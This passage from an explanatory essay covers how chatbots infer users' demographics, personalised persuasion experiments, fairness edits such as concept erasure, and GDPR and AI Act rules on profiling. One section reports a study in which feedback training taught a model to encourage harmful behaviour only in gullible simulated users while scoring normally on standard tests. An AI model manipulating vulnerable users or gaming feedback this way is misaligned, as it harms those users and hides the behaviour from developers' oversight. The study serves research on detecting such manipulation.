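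Studies designed to measure that benefit have found little or none. In their 2024 experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts showed people a single 200-word message from GPT-4 on one of four political issues. Messages tailored to the reader's real attributes moved opinions by 4.83 points on average, and the best untargeted message moved them by 6.20. The difference wasn't significant overall (P = 0.226), but on two issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse. Giving GPT-4 more attributes, up to nine, didn't reliably make its messages more persuasive.

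Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several possible reasons for this result. The best argument for a policy may have little to do with who is reading it. GPT-4 may also misrepresent or oversimplify what a group believes, making its tailored messages seem stereotyped. In their later *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stressed that their result doesn't show that AI personalisation can't work, and that they expect other experiments to find advantages.

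The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues was large enough to detect a small advantage from personalisation. It involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues, and participants talked with a model instead of reading a message. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put each participant's initial opinion and reasons for it into the prompt, retrained models on conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political details, or used the same data to choose the most persuasive draft reply.

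Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no personalisation method added more than one point in any of the experiments. A basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, while an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. That 2.26-point gain is about five times the average gain from personalisation. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

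A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, using the same information-heavy approach, with human experts. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, the AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

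The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it wrote, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. Of 14 audience characteristics, only prior opinion and prior knowledge of the issue reliably changed the size of that lead. The study did not compare tailored messages with untailored ones, but demographic targeting has less to add if a method already works in almost every subgroup.

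These effects are also mostly short-term. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. However, a chatbot that someone uses every day could repeat its argument, and a one-off experiment can't measure the effect of that repetition.

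### When the profile is a guess

The persuasion experiments relied on traits that participants had reported in a survey. A chatbot that has to infer them will make mistakes, and mistakes can remove the benefit of targeting or reverse it. In the example with messages A and B, suppose the campaign guesses each person's gender with accuracy *p* and always acts on its guess. If there are as many men as women and errors are equally common for both, then

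average effect = 6 + 1.5*p*

The campaign must guess correctly at least two-thirds of the time to match the 7 points it would average by sending A to everyone. Kimi K2.6 guessed users' gender correctly in 58.6% of single PRISM conversations. At that accuracy the campaign would average 6.88 points, so it would do better to ignore the guesses. A more careful campaign would target only the people it was sure about.

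Experiments that deliberately used the wrong profile suggest that errors make messages less persuasive. When Hackenburg and Margetts tailored messages to incorrect attributes, the effect fell to 3.12 points, half the effect of the best untargeted message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, found that falsely personalised messages did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalised messages did better in only one.

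Demographics may also be a poor basis for tailoring messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that messages fitted to people's personalities or values can outperform generic ones, although large studies have found little benefit from microtargeting. ChatGPT's notes about its users contain many wishes, beliefs and worries. The political experiments gave the models only short survey answers, with at most a few sentences of opinion, so their small effects may not carry over to a chatbot with months of such notes.

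### Training that teaches a model whom to manipulate

In the persuasion studies, researchers told the model to change people's minds. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues) tested whether a model could learn to manipulate particular users without being told to. The experiment, from November 2024, used Llama 3 8B, a small model even then.

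The researchers trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. The model replied to a simulated user, and another language model rated the reply as that user would. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the process repeated with the updated model. In one setting, users described a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, to a chatbot therapist. Some simulated users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the rest rewarded sound advice.

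Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and behaved appropriately with the others. To see why such a small minority can matter, suppose most users give a sound reply an average rating of 0.90 and a harmful reply 0.10, while gameable users give the sound reply 0.20 and the harmful one 0.90.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.886 |
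| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.116 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.900 |

If the model couldn't tell users apart, training would discourage manipulation, because harmful replies would offend 98% of users. Once the model can infer enough about users to tell them apart, it gets the highest rating by manipulating some and not others. The gain in rating is only 0.014, but training keeps rewarding it.

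A developer who looked only at averages would also miss this manipulation, and could miss unequal treatment in the same way. In many cases the manipulative models scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out problematic conversations. Both helped in some settings, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

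The experiment made the gameable users easy to recognise. Another model wrote each user's background and was told to imply that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Real users seldom come with such a description. Llama 3 8B also played the users who gave the ratings, so the trained model may have found its own judgements unusually easy to exploit. No real people took part, so the experiment measured what the model wrote, not whether it would harm anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, treats these as separate questions and studies both with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) discusses how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users of AI assistants.

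Gullibility and dependence aren't demographic attributes, and nothing in the training rewarded the model for estimating age or income. But if older or poorer users were more likely to reward bad advice, the same process would favour a model that could recognise them. Stored memories could make such users easier to recognise. The note about the user who relied on ChatGPT because they had no doctor resembles the descriptions that identified the gameable users in the experiment.

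## Showing, correcting and removing the user model, and what the law requires

Users need to see an estimate before they can correct it, so Chen and colleagues connected their 2024 probes to a prototype called TalkTuner, which puts a dashboard next to a chat window. For age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, the dashboard shows the probe's most likely category and a percentage. Every attribute starts as "unknown", and the readings change as the user types. The user can also pin an attribute at 100% or 0%, and TalkTuner then steers the model to match and generates a new answer.

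### The TalkTuner user study

The 19 volunteers who tried the probes, 11 women and 8 men, also tested the dashboard. Each did one task with a plain chat window, one with the readings visible, and one with the readings and controls. They thought aloud as they worked and gave interviews afterwards.

Most participants liked it. On average, they rated their wish to see the user model at 6.11 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. But five called the chatbot's inferences about them uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, some because a company might use the inferences for targeted advertising.

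The readings were right less often for women than for men, and some of the women found this frustrating. One said she felt a little offended at not being understood.

The same woman got better answers when she pinned the gender setting to "male". She said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Three other participants also got longer or more detailed answers with the "male" setting. Another participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then moved the socioeconomic status setting towards "low", and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days.

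These discoveries are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because the participants knew which setting they had chosen and each compared only a few answers. The controls may also steer the model further than an ordinary conversation would. The woman got better answers when she steered the model strongly towards "male", but this doesn't establish that the unedited model gave her worse answers because it inferred that she was a woman.

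### Whether the display informs or misleads

One male participant kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard indicated that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. The classification was wrong, but the dashboard apparently reported it accurately, so he could see why he was getting dresses and what to change. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, where the dashboard's reading didn't match the user but did match the chatbot's behaviour.

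A reading can also be wrong about the model. Suppose the dashboard shows "female" because the man mentioned a wedding, while the model is suggesting dresses only because many texts about weddings mention them. The dashboard would then give him a false explanation for the reply. He knows that "female" is wrong about him, but he can't tell whether the model inferred it or the dashboard misread the model.

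Chen and colleagues defend an imperfect display by comparing it to early fuel gauges, which swung as the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel. But a driver can check the gauge against the tank, while a TalkTuner user can check the display only against the replies, which the conversation's topic, rather than the user model, could have produced. The risk of a false explanation is also substantial in everyday chats, since Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on artificial messages lost most of their accuracy on natural conversations.

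The display may also lead people to trust the chatbot for the wrong reason. Ten participants associated their trust in it with how accurately it modelled them. But an accurate user model is no reason to trust the answers, because a chatbot has to identify a woman correctly before it can treat her worse for being one. Participants who tried other settings often noticed stereotypes and trusted the chatbot less. The controls were probably more informative than the percentages because they let people compare answers, even if steering exaggerated the differences.

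Correcting an inference also has a drawback, because the user has to tell the company her gender or class. One participant pointed out that having to mark oneself as "low" in socioeconomic status could be unpleasant. Not everyone wants neutral answers, either. The man who was offered dresses would have welcomed stereotypically male suggestions.

### Steering back to a stated identity

If a user has already stated her identity, the provider could correct the model without asking her to change anything. In their 2025 study of stereotyped interests, Neplenbroek and colleagues tried this on conversations where the user's stated identity conflicted with the stereotypes. They steered some layers along their probe's direction for the stated group, choosing the strength separately for each model. They then checked how the model would complete a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is"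 at the end of the conversation. For every group, the stated group was the most likely completion in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups it was the most likely in all of them. The models, including OLMo, which had tended to lose track of the stated group, also mentioned it more often in their answers.

This is good evidence that steering can restore an identity that stereotypes have displaced, but weaker evidence that users would get better help, because the test counted mentions of the group. A man who wants advice on sewing a jacket may not want the reply to dwell on his being a man. Stronger steering degraded the answers until they consisted only of the group's name. A short reminder in the prompt, such as "The user is a man", might also restore the identity.

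Many users never state their identity. For these users, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards the probe's "no information" category, hoping to undo the effect of stereotypes. This sometimes made the models less likely to give the stereotyped group as a completion, but when users asked for advice or a story, the models generally mentioned that group more often than before. One possible reason is that the probe learned "no information" from opening messages in which users said only that they had some questions. Steering towards that category may make a conversation look more like an opening message without removing the effect of a stereotyped detail such as miso soup.

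### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

The best results for removal come from a test of job applications. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models which candidates to interview. They used real CVs from the information technology sector and changed only the names, so the same CV seemed to come from a Black or white candidate, or a woman or a man. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring.

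In a simple version of the task, the instructions worked, and interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points on the four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap on Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared on GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

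The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers deleted the phrases in Meta's description about valuing people from all backgrounds, which might have explained this direction, but the gaps remained about as large.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but not when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned either.

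To remove the bias, they used *affine concept editing*, a variant of ablation. Ablation sets the score along a direction to zero, which can leave the model in an unusual state if neither group normally scores near zero. Affine editing instead sets the score to *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

**a′** = **a** − (**a** · **v** − *b*)**v**

The earlier activation (3, 1) has a score of 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If one group averages 2 and the other 0, the midpoint is 1, and the edit changes the activation to (2.04, −0.28), which scores 1. As in ablation, every candidate gets the same score, but this score is within the model's usual range. In early trials, plain ablation damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

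The researchers found the race and gender directions using short, machine-written scenarios, then applied the edit at every layer and token while the models read the real CVs. On the four open models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and were usually under 1 point. Accuracy on a standard exam-style test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

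The edit also worked when the CVs gave no name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network, either from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges by up to about 7.6 points, and the edit removed most of that gap. The models could also have been responding to the colleges' prestige or region, but the researchers had found the race direction in text unrelated to these colleges, so the edit's success suggests that the models were responding partly to race.

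This is a much clearer result than Yan and colleagues got with films, where exact deletion usually had little effect and a prompt sometimes worked better. Several differences could explain this. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer rather than a few, a name is a more direct signal than a festival or a playground game, and the hiring models only had to answer yes or no.

Adding the edit to the anti-bias instructions achieved what the instructions alone didn't. Because the edited models still had those instructions, this doesn't show that editing is generally better than prompting. The effect has been shown only for models judging a third person on a CV, with two races and two genders, so we don't know whether the same edit would equalise the advice a chatbot gives its own user.

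### Why a trait can survive erasure

Removing one direction doesn't necessarily remove the information. Suppose an activation has two entries. For women it is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and for men it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with each group's two values equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear probe trained in the usual way would end up with weights of zero and do no better than chance. But multiplying the two entries gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a classifier that can multiply them would never make a mistake.

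In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved the general rule behind this example. An edit prevents every linear probe from telling groups apart if and only if it gives all groups the same average activation. Their method makes the smallest change that achieves this. But a language model's later layers aren't linear, so they might still use information that a linear probe can't find. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

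They tested the method on short online biographies, using BERT, an older language model, to turn each one into a list of numbers. A separate classifier predicted the person's profession from those numbers. Before the edit, its accuracy typically differed by 19.8 percentage points between men and women in the same profession. The edit reduced this gap to 8.4 points, but it rose to 15.8 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited numbers, even though no linear probe could detect gender in them. Erasing a trait from the numbers therefore doesn't guarantee that a system that uses them will treat people equally.

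Stronger edits can also defeat nonlinear classifiers, but they tend to remove useful information. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) measured this in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* on the same kind of biographies by keeping only a few dimensions.

| Edit | Gender predicted correctly | Profession predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Keep 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Keep 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
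| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Reducing gender accuracy to near guessing lowered profession accuracy by about 15 points, and reducing it further lowered profession accuracy by another 11. Newer methods lose less. The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) kept profession accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy at about 56%. It trains one network to compress the activation so that the result is independent of gender, and a second to rebuild the original activation from the compressed version and the person's gender. If the second network rebuilds the activation perfectly, the compressed version has lost only the information about gender.

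That guarantee assumes that everything else in the activation is unrelated to the trait, which is seldom true for a chatbot user. If women ask about nursing more often than men do, a model can't keep all the information about nursing and lose every clue to gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases it is impossible to erase the trait completely and preserve everything else. They also warn that erasure is "not a fairness guarantee" and can give false protection if it removes too little.

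A chatbot may also reconstruct an erased estimate of a trait from the user's earlier messages. An edit at a few layers or at the last token leaves those messages in the conversation, and the model reads them again for each new word.

### Topics, and users who need the distinction

Even perfect erasure wouldn't stop topics from acting as proxies. In the earlier example, talk of job searches lowered the average salary recommendation for younger users by $80. A model with no trace of age in its activations would produce the same gap. To close it, a developer would have to stop the job search from affecting the recommendation, which means deciding whether that effect is legitimate. Someone out of work may need different negotiating advice, but a preference for cheap hotels is a weaker reason to suggest a lower salary.

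Erasure can also remove distinctions that benefit some users. Yan and colleagues point out that deleting a model's age direction could remove suitable recommendations for children along with stereotypes, so they present their edit as a way to study causes, not as a fairness measure ready for use. If a ten-year-old who mentions playground games asks for five films, the model's estimate of his age might be all that keeps a violent thriller off the list. A separate system, such as the one ChatGPT uses to predict age, could still restrict his account, but not every product built on a model has one.

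Hiring is an easier case than medical advice, because race and gender should almost never affect a hiring decision, while age and sex often should affect medical advice. A provider that erased age and sex everywhere would reduce stereotyping but make some medical answers inaccurate.

### Profiling and inferred traits under the GDPR

The EU's GDPR regulates inferences as well as facts that people provide. Article 4 defines *personal data* as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It defines *profiling* as automated processing of such data to evaluate someone, for example to predict her economic situation, health, interests or behaviour. A company that estimates a customer's wealth from her chats and uses the estimate to choose offers is profiling her.

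Profiling is lawful if the company has one of the grounds in Article 6, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. Article 9 also forbids processing *special categories* of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. Age, gender, education and income aren't on the list, so the law protects users much more against inferences about their race than about their income.

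In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 covers sensitive facts that data reveal only indirectly. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, including the name of his spouse or partner, and the authorities published such declarations online. Readers could deduce his sexual orientation from that name, so the Court held that publishing it counted as processing special-category data.

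A year later, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), the Court added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. On that reasoning, Article 9 covers a company that labels a customer "Asian" because she likes miso soup, even if the label is wrong.

It is unclear how far this extends. Almost any long conversation allows someone to deduce something about health, religion or ethnicity, so if the mere possibility were enough, a chatbot would need an Article 9 exception even for conversations about everyday topics. On a narrower reading, Article 9 would apply only if the company draws the inference or makes the conversation available to someone who will. The 2022 judgment doesn't settle the matter for chatbots, because it concerned a name that the authorities had put on a public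 website.

The GDPR also gives people rights over their profiles. They can ask for a copy of their data under Article 15 and have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16. Under Article 21, they can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. Correction works well for a stored note that gives the wrong age. A record that a woman is "70% likely to be male" is less clearly inaccurate, since the company could reply that it only recorded a probability.

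Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The drafters had in mind cases like the automatic rejection of a job applicant. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 might therefore also cover an employer who nearly always rejects the applicants a model recommends rejecting, even if a person formally makes the final decision. It applies less clearly to salary advice, because the user decides what to do with it.

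### Whether a passing activation is personal data

A stored note that a user is "about 70" is clearly personal data. An activation is harder to classify because it exists for a fraction of a second, consists of thousands of numbers that nobody reads, and has no entry labelled "age".

The argument for treating an activation as personal data starts with the broad definition, which doesn't require information to last for a minimum time or be read by anyone. The provider also usually knows whose account the conversation belongs to. In Nowak (C-434/16, 2017), the Court held that opinions and assessments are personal data if they relate to a person by their content, purpose or effect. An activation that leads a chatbot to give someone different advice arguably relates to that person by its effect.

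The opposing argument is that the model's activations may contain only the conversation's subject and wording, from which a probe could later work out an age. Until somebody applies the probe, there may be no assessment of the user to regulate. The same problem made it hard to say whether a model had a belief before researchers asked for one. None of the judgments above concerned a language model's activations, so they leave both positions open.

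For many purposes, it matters little whether activations count as personal data. The user's messages are personal data anyway, so a provider is already processing personal data when it uses them to produce a reply. Once it runs a probe and uses the output, as TalkTuner does, that output is personal data too. The classification of activations matters most for the right of access. A provider can't hand over activations that no longer exist, and under the GDPR's recitals a company shouldn't keep data merely in case someone asks for it. But if the provider has kept both the chat and the language model, it could compute the activations again.

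The European Commission proposed in November 2025 that information count as personal data only for a company that has reasonable means of identifying the person. This would help firms that receive anonymised logs, but it would make little difference to a provider that has the user's name and email address.

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers inferences more explicitly. Its definition of personal information includes any inference a business draws from a consumer's data to create a profile of her characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them internally, though the business needn't reveal the trade secrets behind them. An amendment in force since January 2025 adds that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. An inference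 must still be used to create a profile, so a saved estimate of a user's income fits the definition far better than an activation that lasts only while the model produces one word.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Data protection law mostly covers what a company may know or infer, while Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers what an AI system does to people. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and two of its bans are relevant to user models.

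Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The first also requires that the system impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they wouldn't otherwise have made.

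Suppose an investment company's chatbot identifies customers who are old and anxious about money, then frightens them into moving their savings into a risky fund. That fits the second ban closely, whether the company edited activations, wrote a profile into the prompt or trained the model on sales. Nobody had told the chatbot therapist to exploit the gameable users it learned to encourage. But because the ban includes the words "or the effect", a company selling such a system couldn't defend itself merely by saying that nobody had told the model to exploit them.

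Most of the unequal treatment measured so far falls outside both bans. A salary recommendation that is $300 lower for women is unlikely to count as significant harm, and the second ban doesn't list gender or race as vulnerabilities. The false claim that there are no direct flights to Hawaii is deceptive, but having to take a connecting flight is a minor harm. Under the recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising that complies with the law, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation.

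Even serious cases would be hard to prove. A regulator would have to show that the system changed someone's decision, and the best persuasion experiments found that personalisation added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Those experiments concerned political opinions, though, and a lonely user with months of stored memories may be easier to exploit. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it has a strong reason to avoid a provable violation.

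### Detecting an edit from outside

These rules are hard to enforce against an edit that adds no text to the conversation. An outsider can still look for its effects by creating many accounts, using them to hold two versions of a conversation that differ in only one cue, and comparing the answers. If a model recommends a product in half of its replies to one version, she would need about 1,600 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 5 percentage points in the other.

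Detecting the edit takes many more conversations if the provider targets only some users. Suppose the provider edits activations for only 2% of accounts, raising the recommendation rate for those accounts by 50 percentage points. The average rise is then one point, and she would need about 39,000 conversations with each version. If the provider chooses its targets from long histories or payment records, her new accounts might never be among them. Real users who donate their chats would be more likely to include some targets, but their conversations would also differ in topic.

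Even a clear difference wouldn't show what caused it, because a hidden system prompt, a stored memory, retraining or the model's ordinary response to the cue could produce the same answers as an edit. For an open-weight model, the outsider could run the published version on the same text and compare the probabilities of each next word. If she knew the full prompt and settings, a consistent mismatch would suggest that the operator had altered something. Commercial providers rarely publish the weights of their main models, so she usually couldn't make this comparison.

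Proof of an edit would therefore normally have to come from inside the company, from a whistleblower or an investigator with access to the code. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand information and obtain access to a company's premises and equipment. An inspector could look for the code, the stored directions and a record of which accounts received the edit. Of these, the record would be the easiest for a company to avoid keeping, and without it a user might never learn whether the edit had applied to her.
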